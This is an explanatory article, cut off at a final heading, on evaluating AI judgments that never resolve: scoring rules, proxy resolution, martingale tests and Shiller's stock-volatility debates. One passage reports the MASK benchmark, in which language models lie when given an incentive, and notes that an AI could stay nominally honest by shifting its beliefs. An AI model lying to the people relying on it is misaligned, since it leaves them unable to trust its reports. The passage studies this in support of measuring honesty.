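# Evaluating AI judgments when the true answer is never known

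## What can be tested when a question never gets an answer

People usually evaluate a judgment by waiting for the true answer and comparing the two. This is impossible for some of the questions people ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the true answer never becomes known. Economists, statisticians and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have worked out a good deal about what can still be tested.

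Suppose a foundation funds a research programme and asks an AI system every month for the probability that the programme will prove worthwhile in the long run. The system reports 0.7 in January, 0.6 in February after a disappointing interim result, and 0.65 in March. The foundation can never learn the right answer, because the benefits of research have no end date and a finding that goes unused for forty years may still become useful. It still wants to know whether the reports deserve any weight.

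### Questions that resolve late, at a cost, or never

In forecasting, the *resolution* of a question is the event that settles it and lets people compare a judgment with the truth. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone can observe it.

Researchers who test AI forecasters mostly pick questions that are sure to resolve. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, each question has an exact event, a measurement source and a resolution date. The prompts in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instruct an AI agent to refine a draft question until it is "clearly and unambiguously resolvable". For example, a question about whether Putin and Zelensky will meet has to define a meeting. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark drawn from the forecasting platform Metaculus, leaves out ambiguous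 questions and those with a subjective resolution. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they would exclude the foundation's question, which has no date and depends on the meaning of "worthwhile". A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence of skill at a different kind of task.

Some questions resolve only after a long time. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a forecast for the year 2100 will resolve, but the people who asked may not live to see it. Lehmann also describes an adviser whom a firm will pay only if it survives the quarter. Her best strategy is to report zero risk of bankruptcy, whatever she believes, because she won't be paid if the firm goes bankrupt. Experts on global catastrophes have the same incentive.

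Other questions could be answered soon if somebody paid for the work. For example, we could find out whether a published experiment replicates by running it again, but nobody will rerun most experiments.

Some questions never resolve, for different reasons. The horizon may be endless, as with the research programme or a share whose price is a forecast of dividends that continue indefinitely. The question may concern something that did not happen. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the court jails him. Or the question may ask for a judgment of quality or value, such as a teacher's grade or the merit of a research plan. The foundation's question has all three problems, since "worthwhile" also means worthwhile compared with whatever else the money could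 have bought.

### Accuracy, rationality and honesty

A foundation that doubts the monthly reports may doubt the system's *accuracy*, which is whether its beliefs match the ground truth. It may doubt the system's *rationality*, which is whether its beliefs together obey the laws of logic and probability (*coherence*) and whether it revises them as the evidence warrants. Or it may doubt the system's *honesty*, which is whether its reports match its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

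Researchers who study human judgment have made these distinctions for decades. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished how well a weather forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment from how well it matches the weather. Psychologists distinguish coherence from "correspondence", meaning agreement with the facts.

Contradictory answers show that a judge has made an error, but consistent answers are little evidence that it is right. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. It must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more, because a winner has to survive. If the model answers 50% and 30%, at least one answer is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which. A model that answers 50% and 80% passes the test, and would pass even if Argentina had a hopeless team. Even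 a baseless method, such as rating research programmes by their directors' star signs, can pass if its probabilities are consistent.

Inferring an error from a contradiction assumes that a true answer exists, even if it is unknown, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption seems safe for the football team, but it can be disputed for the worth of a research plan. There, a contradiction shows only that the judge has no single view on which the foundation could act.

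Most studies of people have found only a weak connection between coherence and accuracy, according to *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017). But when researchers combined forecasts, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tasks could make the result more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. In the paper's own surveys, "superforecasters", the top 2% in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence, were at least as coherent as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. Coherence is therefore some evidence of accuracy, which can help when combining many people's forecasts but is risky to rely on when assessing a single judge.

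Mellers and colleagues also describe a more modest check for when neither standard is available, which is whether the judge treats like cases alike. In one study, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 38% of the repetitions, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than ten percentage points. The researchers had no way to find out what had happened to the patients, but they did not need to know that to measure consistency.

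A person can also be honest without being accurate, as when someone gives wrong directions in good faith. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, quote a case where a true answer misleads. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention her date with him the night before. On their account, saying only what one believes is too weak a standard, and an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reason for trust. Tests on probabilities still use the weaker standard, but a bare number leaves little room for Mary's kind of evasion.

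Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately in language models. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also raised the same fact in a situation that gave the model a reason to lie. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the fact as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are old, but they show that testing a model's knowledge is a poor substitute for testing its honesty.

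Only one of those two comparisons uses the ground truth. To catch a lie, Ren and colleagues needed only the model's statement and its belief. In principle, the foundation could do the same with a question that never resolves. In practice, the belief is hard to establish, and a model that gives the same false answer in neutral and in tempting conditions passes as honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that a system might stay honest while stating falsehoods by changing its beliefs to match them, and concludes that enforcing honesty alone would probably not be enough. Requiring true statements instead would not help the foundation, which has no ground truth to check them against.

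### A scoring rule needs an outcome

For questions that do resolve, one formula takes care of much of this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where he saw forecasters "hedging": under the scoring systems of the day it could pay to forecast something other than what one expected. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that the bureau score them by squared error. For a yes-or-no question, in the form now usual, the Brier score is

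loss = (report − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower loss is better. (Brier's original adds the same squared error for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster's real belief is 0.7. By her own lights, the expected loss from each report is:

- Reporting 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- Reporting 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

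Exaggerating raises her expected loss by 0.04. In general, with belief *q* and report *r*, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when she reports what she believes.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for scoring probabilities under which reporting one's real belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of somebody who believes Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the bureau penalized our forecaster by the unsquared distance between report and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting her real belief of 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting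 1, so she would claim to be certain. Lehmann notes that a proper rule makes truthfulness the best policy only for people who care about the expected score and are indifferent to risk.

Under the formula, the January report of 0.7 on the research programme has a loss of 0.09 if the programme proves worthwhile and 0.49 if it does not, but the foundation never learns which. Averaging the two losses using the system's own probability would reward false certainty, because the average for a report of *r* is *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.21 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at 1.

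*Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has the same gap. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated judge gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, so checking calibration requires knowing which claims were true. Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, while sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are, depends on the forecasts alone. The foundation could measure sharpness today, but a judge who is confident and often wrong would also score high.

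A proper rule can still reward honesty when a question is expensive to check, provided there is some chance of a check. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, and Lehmann observes that the chance of a check is such a constant. If an agency asks for beliefs about ten experiments and will replicate one of them, picked at random, the expected losses in the example shrink from 0.21 and 0.25 to 0.021 and 0.025, and the honest report is still the best one. When the chance of a check is zero, every report has an expected loss of zero, so the rule gives no incentive to be honest. A question that is very unlikely to resolve therefore differs in kind from one that never will, at least for a forecaster who responds to small expected gains.

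### What a substitute outcome does

The foundation might use *proxy resolution*, which means scoring a judgment against a substitute for the truth, such as a later forecast, a panel's verdict or another model's answer.

Say it convenes a panel of experts, and that such panels lean towards generosity. When a programme really is worthwhile the panel says yes 90% of the time, and when it is not the panel still says yes 40% of the time. The AI system knows this, and its belief is 0.7. It should then expect a yes with probability

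0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

Scored against the panel's verdict, a report of 0.75 has an expected Brier loss of 0.1875, while the honest report of 0.7 has 0.19, so the system does best to report 0.75. The scoring rule still works correctly, but it now elicits the system's belief about the panel's verdict. The distortion is small here but much larger for a system that thinks the programme is almost certainly worthless. If its belief is 0.1, its best report is 0.45, and even a belief of 0 would not justify a report below 0.4.

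If one knows the panel's error rates, one can undo the bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula that combines the loss for "yes" and the loss for "no" in such proportions that the panel's errors cancel on average. With the rates above it works out as follows:

- If the panel says yes, charge 1.2 × (loss if true) − 0.2 × (loss if false).
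- If the panel says no, charge 1.8 × (loss if false) − 0.8 × (loss if true).

For a report of 0.7, the corrected loss is 0.01 if the panel says yes and 0.81 if it says no. A yes has probability 0.75, so the expected loss is 0.0075 + 0.2025 = 0.21, the same as when scoring against the truth, and 0.7 is again the best report. However, the correction makes the scores noisier. The gap between the two losses is 0.8, twice what it would be without the correction, and it widens as the panel gets less informative. If a panel says yes to 60% of good programmes and 60% of bad ones, its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

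The difficulty is knowing the error rates. To measure directly how often panels approve worthless programmes, the foundation needs some programmes whose worth is settled. Liu and Chen show that, under further assumptions, one can instead estimate error rates from how often independent judges agree. If those assumptions don't hold, the foundation has to use error rates from questions that do resolve and hope that panels err in the same way on the ones that don't.

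### The martingale property

When there is no outcome, rationality is easier to test than accuracy, and the foundation can use the monthly reports to test it. If the system expects in January that its February number will be higher on average, it already has grounds for a higher number and should report that number in January. Under this rule, called the *martingale property*, a rational judge's expected future belief equals its present belief, so it cannot predict which way it will revise on average.

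The proof is short. Let *Y* be 1 if the programme proves worthwhile and 0 if not. Write *I*ₜ for everything the judge knows in month *t*, and *p*ₜ = E[*Y* | *I*ₜ] for its belief in that month. Provided the judge forgets nothing, *I*ₜ₊₁ contains *I*ₜ, and

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ] = E[ E[*Y* | *I*ₜ₊₁] | *I*ₜ ]
= E[*Y* | *I*ₜ] = *p*ₜ

The first line substitutes the definition of next month's belief. The second applies the law of iterated expectations, under which today's best estimate equals the average of the best estimates one might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is.

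A judge with a belief of 0.7 should move to 0.63/0.75 = 0.84 after a yes from the panel and to 0.07/0.25 = 0.28 after a no. Before the verdict, the judge's expected belief afterward is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.70. A yes is three times as likely as a no, but the drop after a no is three times as large as the rise after a yes, so the expected change is zero.

*Y* appears in the proof, but nobody has to observe it. It also doesn't have to be a yes or a no, and could be the value of an endless stream of benefits. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this to judge changes of belief without knowing what the right belief was. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the property to language models as E[Δ*b* | *b*_prior = *p*] = 0 for every *p*, which means that the average change should be zero whatever the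 model's starting belief. They test value-laden questions as well as forecasts. By "belief" they mean only the confidence that a model expresses in its output, and they leave aside whether it believes anything in the human sense.

A single series of reports can seldom show that the rule has been broken. A run of 0.7, 0.6, 0.65 is compatible with perfect rationality, since each new result may have been unexpected. The foundation would have to check across a few hundred programmes whether, for example, reports above 0.5 tend to rise further the following month. It would also have to keep the question fixed and make sure the system still has last month's evidence.

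The proof uses the judge's own expectation, but a tester can only average over what actually happened and must assume the two match. If a funding crisis sets back every programme in the sample in the same year, a rational judge will seem to have been predictably optimistic. Conversely, a judge that reports 0.7 every month, whatever the news, satisfies the equation exactly.

Methods for questions that never resolve fall into two groups. *Tests of coherence* use only the judgments, checking whether they contradict each other or whether their revisions over time are predictable. These tests can show that a judge is irrational, but not how close it is to the truth. *Proxy resolution* keeps the scoring rule and uses a substitute for the missing outcome, so how well the score measures accuracy depends on how closely the substitute is related to the truth.

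## The variance-bounds test of stock prices, 1981

Judging a share price raises the same problem the foundation faces, but with a century of data available. A share's dividends have no end date, so nobody can ever add them all up and compare the total with the price. Even so, in 1981 Robert Shiller and, independently, Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter published tests of whether share prices could be rational forecasts of those dividends.

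### A price as a forecast

In the model being tested, a share's price is the best available forecast of the discounted value of all its future dividends. Future dividends are discounted because investors could earn a return elsewhere while waiting for them. At a discount rate of 4.8% a year, $1 due in a year is worth about 95 cents now, and $1 due in fifty years about 10 cents. These values shrink fast enough that an endless series of steady dividends has a finite total value.

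Many people buy shares to sell at a profit and give no thought to dividends. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, shows why the model can apply to them anyway. The argument starts by assuming only that investors can never predict a return above or below some constant rate. Today's price then equals the dividend and price they expect next year, discounted by one year. Next year's price depends in the same way on the year after. Repeating the substitution moves the future price further off until only dividends remain, provided that the discounted value of the distant price shrinks to zero. This condition rules out a bubble, in which people pay more than the dividends justify because they expect later buyers to pay more still.

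Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, called the target of the forecast the *ex post rational price*. It is the value a share would have had if investors had known all its later dividends in advance. For year *t* it is

*p*∗ₜ = γ*d*ₜ + γ²*d*ₜ₊₁ + γ³*d*ₜ₊₂ + … and so on without end

where

- *d*ₜ is the dividend for year *t*, which arrives at the end of the year;
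- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, equal to 1/(1 + *r*);
- *r* is the discount rate, which the model takes to be constant.

Shiller adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and *detrended* them, dividing each by a long-run growth path so that a share that kept pace with growth would look flat. For these adjusted series, his estimate of *r* was 4.8% and γ was 0.954.

### Why a forecast varies less than its target

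The ex post rational price is the ground truth for the share price, and nobody ever observes all of it. Rationality still limits how the actual price, *p*ₜ, can be related to it. As before, *I*ₜ is everything investors know at time *t*.

1. If the price is a rational forecast, then *p*ₜ = E[*p*∗ₜ | *I*ₜ].
2. Call the forecast error *u*ₜ = *p*∗ₜ − *p*ₜ. Its expected value is zero whatever investors know, and they know the price.
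3. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the price. If high prices usually turned out too high, investors could improve the forecast by shading high prices down, so it was not the best forecast.
4. Since *p*∗ₜ = *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ and the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add: var(*p*∗) = var(*p*) + var(*u*).
5. A variance cannot be negative, so var(*p*) ≤ var(*p*∗).

The last line is the *variance bound*: a rational forecast varies no more than the quantity it forecasts.

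Suppose a coin pays +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and somebody has to forecast the total of two tosses after seeing the first. The best forecast is the result of the first toss, because the second averages zero. That forecast is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. The total is +2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, so its variance is 2. The forecast error is the second toss, and its variance of 1 equals the difference between the other two.

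A forecaster who overreacts and reports +2 or −2 after the first toss has a variance of 4, which exceeds the bound. But one who reports +1.2 or −1.2 has a variance of 1.44 and passes, as does one who always reports 0. The bound therefore catches only gross overreaction. The equality in step 4 is stricter. The forecaster who reports +1.2 or −1.2 fails it, because the variance of the errors is 1.04, and 1.44 + 1.04 is 2.48 instead of 2.

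The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong because measurements follow the opposite one. An imprecise thermometer's readings vary more than the temperature, since each reading is the temperature plus some noise. Shiller expected readers to object that prices might also be right on average but noisy, which would reverse the bound. He replied that a forecaster who is right only on average is adding noise to the best forecast and would do better to leave it out.

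This bound would be of little use for the foundation's monthly probabilities. If 60% of programmes prove worthwhile, the outcomes have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and no set of numbers between 0 and 1 that averages 0.6 can have a higher variance. An AI system whose reports had the right average would therefore pass even if it overreacted wildly. The bound is useful for quantities with no upper limit, such as a price or an estimate of total benefits.

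### Building the target from a finite record

Shiller used two sets of annual data. The first was Standard and Poor's index of American shares from 1871 to 1979. This index is broad, but its composition changes over time, so the dividends investors forecast in one decade may have been for a different portfolio from the one in the index later. The second set was narrower and began with the thirty shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average of 1928. Shiller kept the portfolio constant by following those companies through mergers and name changes to 1979, although only 17 of them were still in the published average by then.

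Neither record contains the dividends paid after 1978. To get round this, Shiller used the fact that each year's ex post rational price depends on the next year's:

*p*∗ₜ = γ(*d*ₜ + *p*∗ₜ₊₁)

Given a value for 1979, one can compute the value for 1978, then 1977, and so on back to the start of the sample. The 1979 value was missing, so Shiller used the average detrended price over the whole sample, which was 145.5 for the Standard and Poor's series.

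Shiller assumed the 1979 value, but that assumption matters less for earlier years. Its weight in the 1871 value is γ¹⁰⁸, or about 0.0063, so if the true 1979 value was 100 points higher than he assumed, his figure for 1871 is too low by about 0.6 points. For 1969 the weight is about 0.63, and the same error makes his figure too low by about 63 points. The earliest forecasts had therefore almost resolved when Shiller examined them, while those from the last decade or two still depended heavily on his assumption.

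In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) extended the series to 2013 and plotted the ex post rational price under two assumptions about future dividends to show the uncertainty. The 2013 price was 1,292 if dividends kept growing as they had over the previous ten years, and 669 if they grew as they had over the previous thirty. The 623-point gap shrinks to less than two points when discounted back to 1932 at the 7.6% rate he used in that paper.

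Later researchers often started from the last market price instead. *Volatility* (LeRoy and Steigerwald, 1995) traces this practice to *The Determinants of the Variability of Stock Market Prices* (Grossman and Shiller, 1981). It is a form of proxy resolution, because the market's latest forecast stands in for dividends that have not yet been paid. The substitution is legitimate if prices are rational, since the last price is then the best forecast of what follows. Otherwise, the market's own error enters the target used to judge its earlier prices. Suppose dividends justify a constant price of 146, but the market pays 200 in both 1969 and 1979. Working back from the 1979 price gives a 1969 target of about 180, so the 1969 price appears to be off by 20 points when it is off by 54.

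Shiller's own choice also depends on market prices. He took the terminal value from the average price, and he estimated the discount rate as the average dividend divided by the average price. Together these choices make the target's average roughly equal to the market's. His test can therefore show that prices swing too much, but not that the market was too high or too low for the entire century.

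### The size of the violation

Under the bound, the standard deviation of the actual price should be no larger than that of the ex post rational price. In the Standard and Poor's data, it was more than five times as large, at 50.12 compared with 8.97. In the Dow series, it was more than thirteen times as large, at 355.9 compared with 26.8.

An error in the terminal value is an unlikely explanation. For that error alone to raise the spread of the Standard and Poor's target to 50, the 1979 value would have to be more than twice what Shiller assumed.

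The target is so steady because it averages dividends over decades, and dividends did not stray far from their growth path for long. Even in the Great Depression, Standard and Poor's dividends were 10 to 25% below that path only in 1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938. A shortfall of 25% in all four years would cost an investor about 7 points in total, or less than 5% of the average share price. On this model, an investor who foresaw the whole Depression in 1929 would have had little reason to sell at a much lower price.

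Prices were somewhat related to later dividends. The correlation between the price and the ex post rational price was 0.39 for the Standard and Poor's series and 0.16 for the Dow. But if the price were a rational forecast, then when it was 10 points higher, the ex post rational price would also be 10 points higher on average. Shiller's figures imply that it was only 0.7 points higher for the Standard and Poor's series and 0.1 points higher for the Dow.

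### A bound on surprises

Shiller also derived a limit on how far prices can jump from one year to the next. The *innovation* in the price is the part of its movement that investors did not expect:

δ*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ + *d*ₜ₋₁ − (1 + *r*)*p*ₜ₋₁

An investor begins year *t* with the share and last year's dividend. She had expected them to be worth last year's price plus the normal return. The innovation is the difference between their actual value and the value she expected, and under the model it can come only from news about dividends.

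The amount of such news is limited. By the time a company pays a dividend, the gap between that dividend and the average must equal the sum of all the news that ever arrived about it. News from different years is uncorrelated, so the variances of those pieces of news add up to var(*d*), the variance of dividends. Shiller then looked for the timing that would make prices jump most. If people learned every dividend decades early, discounting would make each piece of news almost worthless on arrival. If they learned nothing until the day of payment, each surprise would concern a single dividend. Prices are most volatile when news arrives smoothly, with the typical size of the news about a dividend *k* years away proportional to γᵏ. Even then,

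σ(δ*p*) ≤ σ(*d*) / √((1 + *r*)² − 1)

where σ is the standard deviation. At a discount rate of 4.8%, price surprises can be at most about 3.2 times as large as the usual variation in dividends.

For the Standard and Poor's data, the limit was 4.72 and the actual figure was 25.57. For the Dow, they were 32.2 and 242.1. This result is useful because the formula contains only observed prices, observed dividends and the discount rate, so it needs no terminal value. It also rules out rare but momentous news as an explanation for the volatility. Such news produces some very large price changes, but the quiet years between them bring the overall variance down.

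The bounds require a rational price to vary no more than the ex post rational price it forecasts, but they don't require it to look smoother. Engel later proved that a rational price's changes from one period to the next are at least as variable as those of the ex post price. The ex post price already reflects all future news, so it doesn't jump when news arrives, but the rational price must. Shiller compared the market to a weather forecaster whose forecasts swing wildly while the temperature barely moves. The comparison fits how far prices range, but it can mislead people about how much they should change from one period to the next.

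The data also allow a direct check of the martingale property, which for prices means that nobody should be able to predict the innovation. Shiller found that the price partly predicted the next year's innovation. In the Standard and Poor's series, a price 10 points higher went with an innovation about 1.5 points lower, and in the Dow series about 2.4 points lower. Both results were statistically significant, though the price explained only 9% of the variation in the innovation in the first series and 12% in the second.

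He still trusted the comparison of volatilities more. If dividends never changed while prices moved as they really did, it would be obvious that news about dividends was not moving the prices. Yet a test for predictable price changes might find nothing in fifteen or twenty years of data, because prices that return to normal slowly are hard to distinguish from prices that never do.

### What Porter and LeRoy found

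Porter and LeRoy (1981), in *The Present-Value Relation*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They had circulated their results as early as 1975, and LeRoy recalls that the stock market's fall in 1974–75 prompted the work. They tested the variance bound and also the stricter condition that the variances of the forecast and its error add up to the variance of the target. The error can be computed from later price surprises, so this condition can also be tested without seeing all the dividends.

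Porter and LeRoy studied an index and individual companies over the period after the Second World War, using earnings in place of dividends. A company that reinvests part of its profit earns more later, so adding up the reinvested profit and the later earnings would count the same money twice. They corrected for this.

Their data violated both relations, but only one of the four violations was significant at the 5% level. West (1988), in *Bubbles, Fads and Stock Price Volatility Tests*, puts the variance of prices at 16 to 148 times its limit in their quarterly data for 1955–73, against 31 to 176 times in Shiller's. These ratios are larger than those above because they compare variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. Their work shows that the result did not depend on Shiller's dividend series or his terminal value, but it is much weaker evidence that the result was not due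 to chance.

### Three assumptions in one test

A violation of the bound shows that something in the model is false, but the model combines three assumptions:

- investors' expectations are rational;
- the discount rate is constant;
- detrended dividends are *stationary*, meaning that they fluctuate around a stable growth path and their spread does not change over time.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) credits Eugene Fama with stressing in 1970 that any test of whether prices reflect information correctly also requires assuming a theory of what returns investors should expect.

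Stationarity lets a researcher use the observed spread of dividends to measure how uncertain investors should have been. Shiller recognized that investors might reasonably have feared something far worse than what happened. He doubted it, because the dividend collapse they feared would have had to be many times deeper than the Depression's, but he conceded that no one could be sure. He recalls that critics objected strongly to his assumption that people essentially knew the trend. Robert Merton was among those who soon disputed stationarity, and others questioned how the test behaves in samples of this length.

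Letting the discount rate change is a different kind of defense of the model, because it changes what the price is a forecast of. The foundation has to keep its question fixed from month to month for the same reason. Nobody observes the discount rate directly, and Shiller pointed out that if it can vary without limit, the model "becomes untestable". For any history of prices and dividends, some sequence of discount rates makes the formula hold exactly.

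Shiller also calculated how much the rate that investors required, after inflation and growth, would have to vary to explain the movement in stock prices. Its standard deviation would have to be at least 4.36 percentage points for the Standard and Poor's series and 7.36 for the Dow. If the normal range is two standard deviations either side of the average, the rate would have run from about −4% to 13.5% for the Standard and Poor's series and from −8% to 17% for the Dow. Shiller considered such swings implausibly large, but that was a judgment about investors rather than a result of the test.

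Tying the discount rate to something observable makes a real test possible again. Grossman and Shiller used consumption, on the theory that people value an extra dollar more in years when they have less to spend. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, they found that a discount rate tied to consumption could explain the volatility of share prices only if the typical consumer was extremely averse to risk.

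## Merton's objection and the dispute over the test, 1983–1995

Shiller's 1981 test used dividends as an outside standard for judging prices. But managers set dividends, and they may look at the share price when they do. Marsh and Merton (1986), in *Dividend variability and variance bounds tests for the rationality of stock market*, developed an argument they first circulated in 1983 that rational prices will always fail the test if dividends follow prices in a certain way.

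### Dividends that follow prices

Many managers prefer a smooth dividend, so they raise it gradually after their company becomes more valuable. Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, describes such a dividend as a positive distributed lag of past prices, which means a sum of past prices with positive weights. In the simplest version, managers pay out the discount rate times an average of past prices:

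*d*ₜ = *r* × *a*ₜ

where *a*ₜ is a weighted average of prices up to year *t*. Shiller built his ex post rational price, here the *target*, by working backward with *p*∗ₜ = γ(*d*ₜ + *p*∗ₜ₊₁). Because γ*r* equals 1 − γ, substituting the managers' rule gives

*p*∗ₜ = (1 − γ)*a*ₜ + γ*p*∗ₜ₊₁

Each year's target is now an average of past prices and the next year's target. The last target in the series is the average price over the sample, so every target is a weighted average of the prices it is used to test. Averaging smooths a series, so the target varies less than the price.

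Take a share with a discount rate of 25%, so that γ is 0.8. At the end of each year, managers pay 25% of the share's price at the start of that year. Each year's news moves the price up or down by 20 with equal probability. A shareholder can expect a return of exactly 25%, all of it from the dividend, so the price is rational. Suppose the price goes up once, down twice and up again:

| Year | Price | Dividend at year's end | Target |
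|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 101.2 |
| 2 | 120 | 30 | 101.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 | 96.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 100.0 (assumed) |

The target for year 4 is 0.8 × (20 + 100) = 96, and the earlier targets are calculated the same way. The standard deviation of the price is 12.6 and that of the target is 2.3, so the price appears to be more than five times too volatile. The price also exceeds Shiller's limit on surprises, which is 4.2 here, because it surprises investors by 20 every year.

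Under this dividend rule, the targets vary less around the average price than the prices do in every sample in which the price moves at all. If prices and targets are measured by their distance from the average price, the final target's distance is zero, because that target is the average. Each earlier target's distance is a weighted sum of price distances, with weights that add up to less than one. The weights that any one price receives across all the targets also add up to less than one. The squared distances of the targets must therefore have a smaller total than those of the prices.

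The variance bound is still a correct theorem. It compares spreads across all the histories that could have happened, and across those the target does vary more than the price. Shiller's test measures the spread within the one history that did happen. In a long sample the two measures agree if prices keep returning to a stable path, but this price need not return to one.

Merton concluded that the bound is "wholly unreliable" as a test of rationality. For any record of prices, one assumption about dividends implies that rational prices satisfy the bound, and another implies that they violate it. He thought the second assumption more realistic, because financial economists usually assume that percentage changes in prices are stationary but price levels are not.

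In *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance*, Shiller (2003) recalls that he followed a tradition in the finance literature when he assumed a known trend. His main answer to Marsh and Merton was that later tests without this assumption still tended to find excess volatility. He also questioned their evidence about managers, which came from estimating a model in which dividends adjust to earlier prices. When a price rise precedes a dividend rise, managers may have followed the price, or investors may have foreseen the dividend. Campbell and Shiller, in *Interpreting Cointegrated Models*, showed that persistent dividends and noisy prices would produce roughly the same estimates even if managers did no smoothing. This reply weakens the case that managers caused the actual violation, but it does not refute the counterexample, which requires only that managers could set dividends in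 response to earlier prices.

### Bias in short samples

Flavin and Kleidon found that Shiller's method could mislead even when dividends are stationary. The target moves slowly, since neighboring years share almost all of their future dividends. A century of data may therefore cover only part of its normal range, and its sample average will drift toward whatever part that is. On average,

sample variance = true variance − variance of the sample average

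A hundred years of data capture about 97% of the true variance of a series whose year-to-year correlation is 0.5, but about 69% if the correlation is 0.95. Using an assumed value for the last target reduces the measured variance further, because it removes the variation that later dividends would have caused.

West's 1988 survey reports one of Kleidon's simulations with a sample of 100 observations. The true variance of the price was 0.81 times that of the target, which is consistent with rationality, but the estimated ratio averaged 2.2. West adds that Marsh and Merton's example can be seen as an extreme case of the same bias.

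Kleidon also simulated rational prices for a share whose dividends followed a random walk, with each percentage change independent of the previous ones. He asked how often the simulated prices would appear as volatile as actual prices. With dividends at about 1.5% of the price, this happened half the time, and at 4% it happened 5% of the time. Shiller replied that dividends had actually averaged about 5% of the price, at which Kleidon's method gave a probability of only 1%. West expected further argument over that figure but doubted that bias could explain the whole result.

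Shiller's reply also shows that a biased statistic can be used if it is calculated in the same way on simulated rational prices and on real ones, so that the bias affects both. LeRoy and Steigerwald point out that the usual practice, rejecting rationality whenever the price varied more than the target, lacked this justification. However, the simulation's reliability depends on its assumptions about dividends.

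### West's bound on surprises

Researchers then looked for tests that would work even if dividends never returned to a trend. West (1986), in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, compared the market with an imaginary forecaster who knows only past dividends. Investors know those dividends and usually much more, so news should surprise them less than it surprises the forecaster.

The proof uses the fact that a forecaster's error today is the discounted sum of all the surprises still to come. If surprises have a constant variance and are uncorrelated from year to year,

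variance of the forecast error = γ² / (1 − γ²) × variance of the surprise

A rational forecaster with more information has smaller errors on average. Because the multiplier is the same for everyone, this forecaster must also have smaller surprises. The formula requires a finite variance only for the errors and surprises, so the dividends may drift without limit.

For example, suppose that each year two independent shocks, each with a variance of 1, permanently change the dividend, and that γ is 0.95. The imaginary forecaster learns about both when the dividend arrives, so his estimate of the share's value has a surprise variance of 400 × (1 + 1) = 800. If investors learn about one of the shocks a year early, they discount its effect by an extra year, and their surprise variance is 400 × (1 + 0.95²) = 761.

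West applied the bound to Shiller's two sets of data and found that the variance of actual price surprises was about four to twenty times the limit. The result was highly significant, and bias could not explain it in a small simulation. West's method avoids two earlier problems because it needs neither an ex post rational price nor a terminal value, but it requires an equation that forecasts dividends from their past values. West's equation allowed the level of dividends to drift, but his proof does not directly cover dividends whose percentage changes are stationary, the case Merton considered standard.

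West changed his explanation of the violation within two years. In his 1986 paper, he found little sign of irrational expectations or a varying discount rate and thought a speculative bubble fit best. By 1988 he found bubbles unsatisfactory and leaned toward *fads*, in which naive investors push prices away from their value for years at a time. He admitted there was little direct evidence for fads either.

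### A comparison with a naive forecast

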